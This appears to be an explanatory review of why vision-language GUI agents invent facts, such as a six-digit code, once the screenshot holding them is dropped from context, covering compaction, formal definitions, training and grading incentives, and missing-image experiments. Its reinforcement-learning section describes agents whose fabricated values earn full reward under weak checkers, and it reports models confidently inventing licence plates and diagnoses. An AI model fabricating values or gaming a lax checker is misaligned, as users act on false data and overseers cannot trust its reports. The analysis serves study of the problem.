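# Hallucination in vision-language agents when the screen they need is no longer in context

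## How a screenshot leaves an agent's context, and what counts as inventing a fact

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It becomes a vision-language agent when it runs in a loop, looking at a screen, acting and looking again. A GUI agent operates apps through their graphical interface, by tapping, clicking and typing. Typical tasks are filling in forms, comparing prices across shops and copying information from one app to another.

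A GUI agent of this kind sees its apps only through screenshots, and a long task produces many of them. The model's context is all the input it receives for its next output. Because context is limited in size and costs money to fill, many agents drop old screenshots as they go. This is usually harmless, since a screen full of menus matters little once the agent has moved on. But some screenshots contain transient facts, which are details shown on one screen, such as a code or a price, that a later step needs. If a dropped screenshot held the only copy, the model reaches the later step without the fact and may make up a plausible value. People call this hallucination, a broad term for confident output without a basis. The narrower term used here, fabrication, means stating or typing a specific detail as fact when nothing in the context supports it.

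A user is harmed only if the screenshot leaves the context, the model answers anyway with a wrong value, and that value is used in an action. Developers' documentation explains well how screenshots leave the context, but it gives no figures on how often models then make something up.

### The agent loop and the cost of a screenshot

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide to screen control with its Claude models, describes a loop that starts when an application sends the model a task and a set of permitted actions. The model returns the actions to take, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at given coordinates or typing text. The application carries them out on a machine and sends back the results, including any new screenshot. The model then outputs either more actions or a final written answer. OpenAI describes the same cycle for its GPT models and adds that the conversation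 and the machine hold separate state, so a message that drops out of the conversation is still in the phone's inbox.

Models process their input as tokens. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. In images, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, it is a block of 28 by 28 pixels, so the token count is the width divided by 28, times the height divided by 28, with both figures rounded up. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels, an ordinary desktop size, takes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens on Claude 4.7 and later models. Older Claude models shrink the picture first and use 1,560. OpenAI counts blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and, for GPT-6 Astra, multiplies by 1.2, so the same screenshot takes 2,448 tokens. OpenAI recommends full resolution for computer use, and at that setting a 4K screenshot takes 9,792 tokens, compared with a handful for six digits written as text.

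A screenshot that stays in the context is also part of the input at every later step. OpenAI bills for all the earlier input tokens in a chain of responses each time, even when the developer continues a stored conversation without resending it. Over 100 steps, an agent that keeps every screenshot therefore processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 images, or about 13.6 million tokens at Anthropic's rate of tokens per image. An agent that keeps only the latest five processes 490, or about 1.3 million tokens. Prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier work on the start of the input if it hasn't changed, lowers the price of keeping every screenshot, but the images still take up just as much room in the context.

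*STAMP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory in phone agents, calls discarding old images an unavoidable necessity of the design, which is fair for long runs but overstated for short ones. Anthropic accepts up to 600 images per request on most models and OpenAI up to 1,500, and twelve full-size screenshots use about 32,000 tokens at Anthropic's rate, so an agent using models like these doesn't have to drop any screenshots from a twelve-step task.

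Developers commonly make that choice anyway, and for decent reasons. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that response quality declines as a conversation grows. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that clearing old results cut token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search test and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of context. In another internal test of search agents, clearing alone improved performance by 29%. Neither test concerned codes on a screen.

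### A code at step 3, a form at step 12

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to rearrange a parcel collection. At step 3 the agent opens a message that contains the collection code, 481906. Over the next eight steps it finds the courier's app, signs in, and picks a branch and a time. At step 12 it reaches a form that requires the code.

This agent keeps its last five screenshots in a sliding window. At step 7 the window covers steps 3 to 7. At step 8 it covers steps 4 to 8, so the screenshot of the message from step 3 is dropped. Step 7 was the agent's last chance to read the code and write it down. When the form appears, the model has only the screenshots from steps 8 to 12 and any text kept with them.

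Real windows are less regular. Anthropic suggests, as a reasonable default, keeping the last three screenshots but pruning only every 25 turns, because pruning every turn would keep changing the start of the input and defeat caching. With one screenshot per turn, the number in context varies between three and 28. A code seen at turn 3 is still there at turn 12 and disappears at turn 25, while one seen at turn 22 lasts only three turns. Perfect recall of codes in a short task is therefore weak evidence of recall in a long one.

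For two of its recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic recommends clearing old screenshots on the server rather than pruning them in the application, because removing an early screenshot invalidates the model's later stored reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Context editing* guide, once the input passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, the system replaces each of the oldest tool results with a line of placeholder text. Each screenshot takes 2,691 tokens and the tool's definition takes about 4,500, so the input reaches the threshold after about 35 screenshots. By default, the system then keeps the three most recent tool uses. Those can be a click, a typed phrase and a screenshot, which leaves the agent with only one screenshot.

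The placeholder is useful because it shows the model that something used to be there. OpenAI offers a blunter method, automatic truncation. According to the *Module* page for OpenAI's Ruby library, the "auto" setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. Under the default setting, "disabled", an oversized request fails, which is a nuisance but can't produce an invented code.

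### What a summary keeps

Many systems have the model summarise the conversation so far, then replace the old turns with that summary. Anthropic and OpenAI both call this compaction. AWS's *Compaction* guide, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud service, describes the basic version, which drops every message before the summary. Anthropic also offers a version that keeps recent turns word for word. Inspect, the model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports trimming, removing selected content, summarising, and the provider's own compaction where one exists. Its recommended setting tries the provider's method first and falls back on a summary.

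In the parcel example, whether the code stays in context depends on how the summary is worded. The summary might contain "opened the message with the code" or "collection code 481906", which are both true and about equally long. The exact line leaves only one candidate for the code. With the vague line, a million six-digit codes remain possible and nothing in the context favours any of them, but the line still records that a code exists and where it was, which is enough for the agent to find it again.

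Any visual detail that the text summary leaves out is permanently lost from the agent's context, as Wang and colleagues say. But they go too far in claiming that hallucination or task failure inevitably follows, because the fact may still exist outside the context. The courier's message, for example, is still on the phone. Other facts do disappear from the screen, as when login codes expire or prices change.

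Whoever writes the summary has to guess what a later step will need. A summariser has good reason to keep the collection code if the user's request mentioned it, but if the form at step 12 comes as a surprise, the code is kept only by luck. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in agents that handle images, sound and video, identifies this as the weakness of turning pictures into text, since the conversion can remove details that nobody expected to matter. The survey also separates context, which is what the model has in front of it now, from memory, which is the mechanism that decides what survives and can come back. It classes an image seen once and then discarded as only an observation.

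Under the standard instructions, whether a detail survives can still depend on luck. With the default summary prompt in Anthropic's developer kit, the model summarizes the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The last item includes "domain-specific details that aren't obvious", which may or may not cover a six-digit number. Anthropic says this kind of compaction is less suited to tasks that need precise recall of early details. Developers can write their own prompt, and they can also give the model a memory tool. With the tool, the model receives a warning as the threshold approaches and can save notes to a file first. Such notes are explicit memory, which is text the agent writes to keep a fact available after its screenshot is gone.

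OpenAI's version is harder to check because it returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. To find out whether 481906 survived, a developer has to ask the model for the code and compare the answer with the original.

### Four things the agent can do at step 12

Suppose the summary has only the vague line. The agent can invent six digits and type them. It can go back to the message, which takes a few extra steps and may clear the form. It can ask the user, if the user is available and willing to help. Or it can stop and report that it no longer has the code. The last two options are both forms of declining, which means saying that the needed evidence is missing instead of answering. If the summary did include the digits, declining would be an error called a false abstention.

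Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, a set of tools for measuring and reducing hallucination in GUI agents, offer a definition that suits this situation. They compare the agent with the best policy available to anyone who has the same information. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The action $a_t$ counts as a hallucination when two conditions hold together:

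$$\pi(a_t \mid \tilde{s}_t) > \pi(a^* \mid \tilde{s}_t) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(\tilde{s}_t, a^*) - Q(\tilde{s}_t, a_t) > \delta$$

Here $\tilde{s}_t$ is the information the agent still has: the instruction, the current screen and the surviving history. $\pi$ is the agent's probabilities, and $a^*$ is the best action given that information. $Q$ is the expected score if the agent takes an action now and then continues as well as its information allows. The tolerance $\delta$ excludes near-ties. In words, the agent prefers a worse action to the best one, and their expected scores differ by more than $\delta$.

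In this example, a completed task scores 1, any other outcome scores 0, the tolerance is 0.1, and the form locks permanently after one wrong code. A guess has a one-in-a-million chance of working, so its expected score is 0.000001. Going back to the message is the best available option and works nine times in ten, so its expected score is 0.9. The gap of 0.899999 is about nine times the tolerance. If the agent gives its invented code a probability of 0.6 and going back a probability of 0.3, both conditions hold and the guess is a hallucination.

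An agent with the step 3 screenshot still in context would type 481906 and score 1. Jin and colleagues deliberately leave this "oracle" out of the comparison. The 0.1 gap between the oracle and an agent that makes the best-informed guess at a route comes from missing information, so they do not count it against the agent. The agent is responsible for the remaining 0.899999 of the shortfall.

However skilled an agent is, it can't reliably enter a code that is no longer in its context. If two phones differ only in the message at step 3, which contains 481906 on one and 275330 on the other, and that message has left the context by step 12, the agent's input is then identical on both phones. Its output probabilities are therefore identical too, and any code it types can be right on at most one phone. Under the definition, the agent hallucinates if it confidently types a code, but not if it simply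 doesn't know the code.

However, the definition measures how much an action lowers the expected score, which is different from whether the agent fabricated something. Suppose the form allows unlimited attempts and the agent can still go back after a rejection. Guessing first then has an expected score of 0.9000001, slightly better than going straight back, so the formula doesn't count the guess as a hallucination. The guess is still a fabrication, because nothing in the context supported the digits. Conversely, a confident click on the wrong button can meet both conditions even though the agent has invented no fact.

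The best action depends just as much on the scoring. If the agent can neither go back nor ask, stopping earns 0 and guessing earns 0.000001 on average, so guessing is the best action under a score that rewards only completion. If the score also subtracts one point when a wrong code locks the form, guessing earns −0.999998 on average and stopping still earns 0. The formula is useful for choosing between them only after someone has decided how many points a wrong code should lose.

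Jin and colleagues treat the typed text as part of the action, so typing each code is a separate action. If an agent has a 0.6 chance of typing some code, spread evenly over all million codes, each code has a probability of 0.0000006. That is far below the 0.3 for going back, so the first condition fails for whichever code the agent types. The definition would work better for lost codes if "type an unsupported code" counted as a single action.

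In practice, nobody can compute the best policy for a real phone, so Jin and colleagues substitute human experts who are limited to the agent's information. That is probably good enough for the parcel form, because a person who sees an empty field and doesn't have the code will go and look for it.

### Other ways to type a wrong code

A wrong number in the form does not prove that the agent fabricated it. The table lists four errors for the parcel example that look the same to someone who sees only the agent's output.

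| Error | What the context holds when the agent types | How the wrong code arises |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The vague summary and the screens from steps 8 to 12 | The model produces six digits that have no source |
| Misreading | The message itself, still visible | The model takes the 0 for an 8 and types 481986 |
| Miscopying | A note with the digits 489106 | The model swapped two digits when it wrote the note, and later types the note faithfully |
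| Outdated value | A correct note of 481906 | The courier sent a replacement code at step 6 and the agent did not update its note |

These errors need different fixes. A sharper image helps with misreading, and checking the note against the screen while the screen is still available helps with miscopying. To catch an outdated value, the agent needs a record of when it saw that value. Guo and colleagues count keeping stale information away from later actions among the main tasks of memory management. Training a model to decline when evidence is missing would not help an agent with a wrong note, because to the agent the evidence appears to be present.

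An agent fabricates a value when nothing in its context supports it, whether or not the value is correct. A guess at a six-digit code is still a fabrication in the one case in a million where it is right. An agent that types 489106 from its faulty note at step 12 has not fabricated anything at that step, although the code is wrong.

To tell the cases apart afterwards, a reviewer needs the exact input the model had at step 12. Ordinary logs can be misleading because the application keeps the full history even when Anthropic clears old results on its servers. A reviewer who finds the courier's message at step 3 in that history may conclude that the model misread the screenshot, when it no longer had the screenshot by step 12. The response includes the number of results cleared, so a developer who saves that field can catch the mistake. The reviewer also needs to check the model's earlier text.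 If the model wrote out the digits while reasoning at step 3, and that reasoning is still in the context, then the context still supports the code even though the screenshot is gone. Anthropic's settings clear old reasoning and old screenshots separately, so either can remain after the other is gone.

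## Theories of why a model answers without the image

When the parcel agent reaches the form without the code, it can go back, ask for the code or stop instead of typing one. Two theories may explain why a model would answer anyway. One concerns how vision-language models learn from images and questions, and the other concerns how developers score the answers. Neither directly covers dropped screenshots, so applying them to codes and prices requires some inference.

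### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, study mirages, which are answers that describe or rely on an image the model never received and show no sign of doubt. They use two propositions to trace mirages to the ordinary training objective.

Each training example has an image $V$, a question $Q$ and a correct answer $A$, and $D$ is the distribution that the examples come from. Lower-case letters stand for particular images, questions and answers. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model gives answer $a$ the probability $p_\theta(a \mid q, v)$ when it receives question $q$ and image $v$. Training tries to make this loss small:

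$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[-\log p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over examples from $D$. The loss is in bits because the logarithms are to base 2. An example's loss is one bit if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1/2, and two bits if it gave 1/4.

The first proposition compares two models. The best possible model, $\theta^*$, matches the true probability of every answer given both the question and the image. Its loss is $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the entropy, or average uncertainty, that remains about the answer for someone who knows both. The other model, $\theta_{\text{text}}$, is the best of those that ignore the image. Ahmed and colleagues define ignoring through a quantity they call grounding:

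$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_V \,\|\, P_{V'})\right]$$

$P_V$ is the model's full set of answer probabilities for a question with image $V$, and $P_{V'}$ is the set for the same question with another image that could accompany it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets are. Grounding is zero only if swapping the image never changes the model's answer probabilities. A model like that can do no better than match how often each answer goes with each question, which leaves a loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. Subtracting the smaller loss from the larger gives the gap in Proposition 1:

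$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Conditional mutual information measures how much the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose a question asks for the monthly price of a subscription, which is 9.99 in 95% of the training screenshots and 11.99 in the rest. The image adds only 0.29 bits of information about the answer. A model that assigns 95% probability to 9.99 and 5% to 11.99 has almost the lowest possible loss without using the image.

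The proof is correct, but it shows only that the two models have nearly the same loss. As Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that training produces the model that ignores the image. They hypothesize that it might, because the language part of the model has already learned to predict text before it meets any images. It therefore answers many questions well from the start, which leaves the vision part little error to learn from. The proposition doesn't depend on this hypothesis.

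### Codes and prices in bits

A random six-digit code has a million equally likely values, so a legible screenshot of it carries $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$ bits, about 70 times as much as the screenshot of the subscription price. Ignoring the image would add 19.9 bits to the model's loss on every question about a code, so training strongly favours reading it. The theory therefore implies that Proposition 1 explains little about invented codes.

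The proposition averages over all the training questions. If 1% of them ask for a code and the other 99% can be answered from the question alone, the average gap is only 0.2 bits. But a model can close the whole gap by using the image only when the question asks for a code, so the loss still favours learning to read codes.

Prices fall in between. Suppose a phone charger is equally likely to have any of the 16 prices from 4.99 to 19.99 in steps of one. The screenshot then carries 4 bits of information about the price. Ignoring it makes predictions worse, though much less so than with a code, and for the subscription it makes almost no difference. Proposition 1 therefore applies to prices to some degree, and more strongly when the price is more predictable.

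Ahmed and colleagues roughly tested this idea by asking five models 4,751 questions with and without the image. The image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on documents and by 75 on photographs containing text, but by only one point on a set of medical exam questions. Without the image, the models answered 80% of the medical questions and well under half of the other two kinds. Question format may account for this pattern, which seems consistent with Proposition 1, because the medical questions were multiple-choice and nearly all the document questions were open-ended. Among questions of the same format, how much the image helped had almost no relation to how often the models answered without it, except in a small group of yes/no questions. Proposition 1 also does not adequately explain why the models answered more than a third of the document questions without the document, since the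 image supplies most of the answer to those questions.

The information lost in a vague summary can be calculated the same way. According to *MIRL* (2026), a study of training models to describe an image before they reason about it, the final answer cannot contain more information about the image than the description preserved. *MIRL* presents this as an analogy to a theorem, since a model can usually still look at the image while it reasons. Once the screenshot is gone, the limit applies strictly, so reasoning over the vague summary in the parcel example recovers none of the 19.9 bits.

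### Training without missing images

Proposition 2 covers the case where the image is missing or is not the one the question is about. The loss is an average over $D$, where every question comes with its proper image, so it never depends on $p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \varnothing)$, the model's answer probabilities when there is no image ($\varnothing$). Two models can therefore behave identically on the training data and have the same loss, even if one declines whenever the image is missing and the other always makes up an answer.

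That much is proved. A model must still output something when the image is missing, and for this step Ahmed and colleagues make an assumption, which they introduce with the word "suppose". They suppose that the model averages over the images that its training makes likely for the question:

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \sum_{v} \hat{p}(v \mid q)\; p_\theta(a \mid q, v)$$

Here $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the model's learned estimate of how likely image $v$ is given question $q$. The sum weights the model's answer for each possible image by that probability. If one kind of image dominates, the result is approximately the model's answer for the most likely image, $v^*$. The model then answers as if it had filled in a typical image and read the answer from it.

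A model may fail to decline when the screenshot is missing because it averages over the responses it would have given to the screenshots that could have been there. If so, a model that declines on 1% of ordinary screenshots would also decline about 1% of the time when the screenshot is missing, since it would have answered from nearly all of the screenshots it is averaging over.

Unlike Proposition 1, this argument applies to random codes, though not in quite the form that Ahmed and colleagues give it. The likely screenshots of a courier's message all contain different codes, so no single $v^*$ dominates and the approximation fails. Without the approximation, the average still puts nearly all the probability on six-digit numbers, spread thinly over the million possibilities, so the model types a code in the right format with arbitrary digits. For the subscription, the most likely value under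 the average is 9.99.

At step 12, the parcel agent still has the screenshots from steps 8 to 12, so its visual input isn't blank. These are real images of the right phone, but none of them shows the answer to the question. Proposition 2 covers this case too.

The problem may be worse for some agents than Proposition 1 suggests. Suppose a developer trains an agent on recordings of people doing tasks and cuts each recording down to the last five screenshots, to match how the agent will run. In one recording, the person types 481906 at step 12, but the screenshot that contained the code has been cut. The training example still treats the code as the correct response. Such training would directly teach the model to fabricate because, by the same mathematics as in Proposition 1, the lowest loss goes to a model that spreads its probability over all plausible codes and never declines.

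The weak point of Proposition 2 is its premise about the data. In the five-model test, the models explicitly declined 43% of the document questions when the image was missing. Either their developers had included some examples of missing images, or the models had generalised from something similar in text. The premise may well be true of the open datasets that researchers use, but it can't fully explain the behaviour of assistants that people already use.

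In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, either asking the question alone or also telling the model that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. On medical benchmarks, the model did as well or better without being told the image was missing. If it had been knowingly guessing all along, the instruction to guess should have made little difference. The result therefore fits a model that answers as if the image were there, but it doesn't show that the model fills in an image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model was picking up hidden patterns in the questions, and the extra instruction might also have changed how it approached them.

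*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) allows that a mirage may rest either on patterns in the text and the dataset or on unsupported visual assumptions inside the model. The ordinary loss penalises neither, so the proved half of Proposition 2 does not favour either explanation.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from grading instead. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

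$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

On a benchmark that gives 0 for both declining and a wrong answer, a guess never scores lower than declining, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a research summary for general readers, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by evaluation scores, so models that guess tend to be chosen.

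The same paper's theory of earlier training is less useful here. It shows that a model trained to predict text will get some facts wrong if they follow no pattern and appear only once in the training data, such as an obscure person's birthday. A collection code also follows no pattern, but unlike the birthday, it cannot be in the training data if the courier generates it after training. Kalai and colleagues also exclude errors that depend on context outside the prompt, and the message needed to give the right code is no longer in the prompt.

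The argument about grading applies despite these differences. It treats uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible graders that accept different answers. For the lost code, there are a million equally likely graders, each accepting only one code, so guessing still has a tiny advantage over declining.

To remove the incentive, a grader can subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing beats declining only when

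$$p - (1 - p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1 + L} = t$$

The threshold $t$ is how confident a model should be before it answers. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Rearranging the formula gives the penalty at which guessing and stopping break even, $p/(1 - p)$. For the three lost facts, the numbers are:

| Lost fact | Information in the screenshot | Chance that the best guess is right | Break-even penalty |
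|---|---|---|---|
| Random six-digit code | 19.9 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| Charger price with 16 equally likely values | 4 bits | 1 in 16 | 0.067 |
| Subscription price, usually 9.99 | 0.29 bits | 19 in 20 | 19 |

Almost any penalty for a wrong answer makes guessing a code worse than declining. But even with a penalty of 9, guessing the subscription price has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so a well-calibrated model would still type 9.99. If nothing in the context supported that price, the answer would be a fabrication. Penalties teach a model to avoid answers that are probably wrong, not answers that have no source. Ahmed and colleagues' training method, TIDE, aims to make the model decline whenever the image does not support the question, however good its guess might be.

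### Agents that earn a reward only for finished tasks

Kalai and colleagues analyse single questions, which a model can only answer or decline. An agent can also go back to the screen it needs. Suppose developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the only reward is one point for a finished task, a wrong guess and an honest stop both earn zero. Let $p$ be the probability that guessing leads to a finished task, and $g$ the probability that going back does so in the remaining steps. The expected rewards are then $p$ for guessing, $g$ for going back and 0 for stopping.

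For the parcel code, with $g = 0.9$, going back is clearly the better choice. Rewarding only success therefore favours looking again over inventing an answer whenever there is time and the screen still exists, so it is not bad in itself. But the agent must try going back often enough during training to discover that it works.

When no steps remain, $g$ falls to 0, and guessing is better than stopping only because about one guess in a million succeeds. Nearly every guess therefore gets the same zero reward as stopping, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. The model will probably keep doing whatever it did before. Rewarding only success is therefore a good explanation of why a model keeps inventing codes, but a poor one of why it starts.

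Predictable prices are more troubling. Guessing the subscription price succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 90% for going back to the screen, so training would favour guessing. It would do so quickly because guesses usually succeed. Guessing gains a larger advantage if the developer also penalizes each extra step.

The quality of the checking matters just as much. If a checker confirms only that the agent submitted the form, a fabricated code earns the full point. If the checker catches a wrong code with probability $c$, a guess earns about $1 - c$ on average, so guessing scores higher than going back when $c$ is below 0.1.

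### Evidence for and against the incentive account

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a similar idea on invented references, which also look fine to anyone who doesn't check them. The study put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models, which had learned only to predict text, to 56.7% after post-training, the training that turns them into assistants. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models.

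The results so far fit the incentive account, but a more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi had predicted in a preregistration that the rise would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't, either in the main analysis or with three more models included. Obedience could explain the results that do fit, since a model that has learned to follow instructions supplies references when someone asks for them, and an empty field labelled "collection code" is the same kind of request. Naboulsi concludes that proving the incentive account would require changing the reward during training.

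*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models some credit during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that rewards can reduce guessing, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary rewards caused the guessing.

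Models also change how often they decline to answer when the prompt states the scoring rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, reports that GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of 4,326 factual questions unanswered when the prompt did not mention scoring, and 1.5% when it explained that only correct answers earned credit. Four frontier models, tested under several scoring rules, all declined more often as the stated stakes rose. But at stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, every one of them scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Stating a better scoring rule in the prompt therefore does not stop these models from overrating their own guesses.

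Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, must always produce a next token and so never chooses between answering and declining. In their view, it learns which words occur together but cannot detect that an answer lacks a basis, so no reward can eliminate hallucination. As evidence, they present tests of the Licensing Oracle, an external checker that compares claims with a store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers.

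The first part of the argument is weak. "I don't have the code" is also a sequence of tokens, and the GPT-5-mini result shows how readily a model can switch between answering and declining. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that models can learn to decline as a pattern, but doubt that a model can tell when the pattern fits. That doubt is reasonable for facts about the world, which a model can't inspect. It is less convincing for a dropped screenshot, because whether the context contains a six-digit code is a property of the input the model has just processed. The Licensing Oracle's success shows that an external check can be enough, but not that one is necessary.

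### Predictions that separate the explanations

More than one of these explanations may be true of the same model, but they predict different behaviour. The table applies each of them to lost facts, which is again a deduction.

| Explanation | Lost six-digit code | Lost price that is easy to guess | Change that should reduce fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image adds little to the question | Little effect, since training strongly favours reading codes | The same price with or without the screenshot | More training questions that only the image can answer |
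| Training never covers a missing image, and the model averages over likely ones | A code in the right format with arbitrary digits | A typical price for that product | Training examples with missing or wrong images, where the correct response is to decline |
| Scoring favours guesses | Going back while steps remain, then almost no preference between guessing and stopping | A guess whenever it is likelier to succeed than going back | Penalties for wrong values, or credit for stopping |

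The simplest test is to run the same model with and without the screenshot. If it reads the code 481906 correctly when the screenshot is in context and invents a code when the screenshot is gone, it was not ignoring the image, and Proposition 1 can't explain why it invented the code.

Varying the number of steps left helps test the incentive account. An agent that responds to its chances of success should go back to the earlier screen when it has ten steps left, but not when it has one. If it types an invented code just as often in both cases, habit or averaging is a better explanation.

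Ahmed and colleagues also predict that training a model to decline to answer will work almost perfectly on blank images and least well on wrong images of the same kind as the right one, because the model can recognise those as wrong only by reading the details. A phone agent faces the harder case, since the screenshots it still has usually look much like the one it lost.

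## Experiments that remove the image and ask the question anyway

The simplest way to find out whether a model answers without evidence is to ask it about an image without sending the image. Researchers and OpenAI ran such tests in 2025 and 2026 and found failure rates from 9% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the prompt and the scoring. Most of these tests cover only the middle step, in which the model answers without the image. They don't cover a screenshot being removed from the context beforehand or an agent acting on the answer afterward.

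### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams, handwriting and licence plates. They sent each question as plain text, with no image and no other instructions. A few questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, also made sense without a picture, so they added "Answer based on the image" to those.

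GPT-5 then judged each response from its text alone, deciding whether it mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones.

Next, the researchers added an instruction similar to those common in tests of vision-language models: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most of the models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A developer who adds a similar line to an agent's prompt to prevent hallucination may therefore cause more of it when the visual evidence is gone.

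Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The companies' own chat apps had acknowledged the missing image more often than the same models did through the API, but adding the line removed that advantage. This is worrying for agents because a log entry such as "took a screenshot" can stay in the context long after the screenshot is gone.

The scoring probably inflates the rates somewhat. The judge, GPT-5, checked whether a response expressed doubt or mentioned the missing image, not whether it described an image, so a general answer that described nothing could count as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues used the same judging prompt with a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, on models that had received blank images. GPT-4o mini classed as mirages 33 (24%) of the 136 responses that a better-informed judge said had acknowledged the problem. If GPT-5 made that mistake equally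 often and made no others, a measured rate of 60% would mean a true rate of about 47%, which is still high.

### Invented plates and diagnoses

The invented details in *MIRAGE* resemble the transient facts a phone agent needs. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was a Texas plate. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, it answered ninety-eight. Other responses contained expiry dates and transcriptions of handwritten notes.

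Different models often invented different answers about the same missing image. For one missing tissue slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro described a missing newspaper as Spanish at one reasoning setting and as Chinese at another. Asking twice may therefore expose an invented code, but it's less likely to expose an invented price, since two guesses at a common price can easily match.

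To measure how one model's invented answers vary, the researchers also told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked for a description and a final diagnosis, repeating the request with 200 random seeds for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together were considerably more common, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This fits the idea that a model averages over likely images, if the medical images it learned from mostly showed disease. However, the prompt included a false claim that an image was attached and a request for a diagnosis, so the frequencies don't show how often an ordinary failed upload would produce a false alarm.

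### Benchmark accuracy without the images

A different part of *MIRAGE* concerns correct answers. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and defined

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the images}}{\text{accuracy with the images}} \times 100\%$$

Without the image, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

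These scores show how far the questions can be answered without their images, but they are weak evidence of how readily a model will make something up. Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 877 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. That is 44%, compared with 65.5% with images, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. But each question has five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting those 20 points from both figures lowers the share it kept to about 52%. For most of the benchmarks, the prompt also required the model to select exactly one answer, which did not allow it to decline.

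Models may infer much of the answer from the wording of the questions. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On a held-out test from the same source, it beat the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model could not infer a courier's random code this way, because the code has no pattern to learn. In Ahmed and colleagues' five-model test, accuracy without the image averaged 57% on multiple-choice questions about microscopy but only 9% on questions about text in photographs, a task much closer to reading a code or a price.

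### Telling the model that its image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also included non-medical questions when they compared GPT-5.1 with and without a notice that the image was missing. They call the version without the notice mirage mode, and the version that gives the notice and asks for a best guess guessing mode.

In mirage mode, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of questions correctly on each of two medical and biological benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, and 48% on MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects. Its accuracy was lower on all three in guessing mode. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects, higher in guessing mode in five, and the same in two. If the added instruction made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

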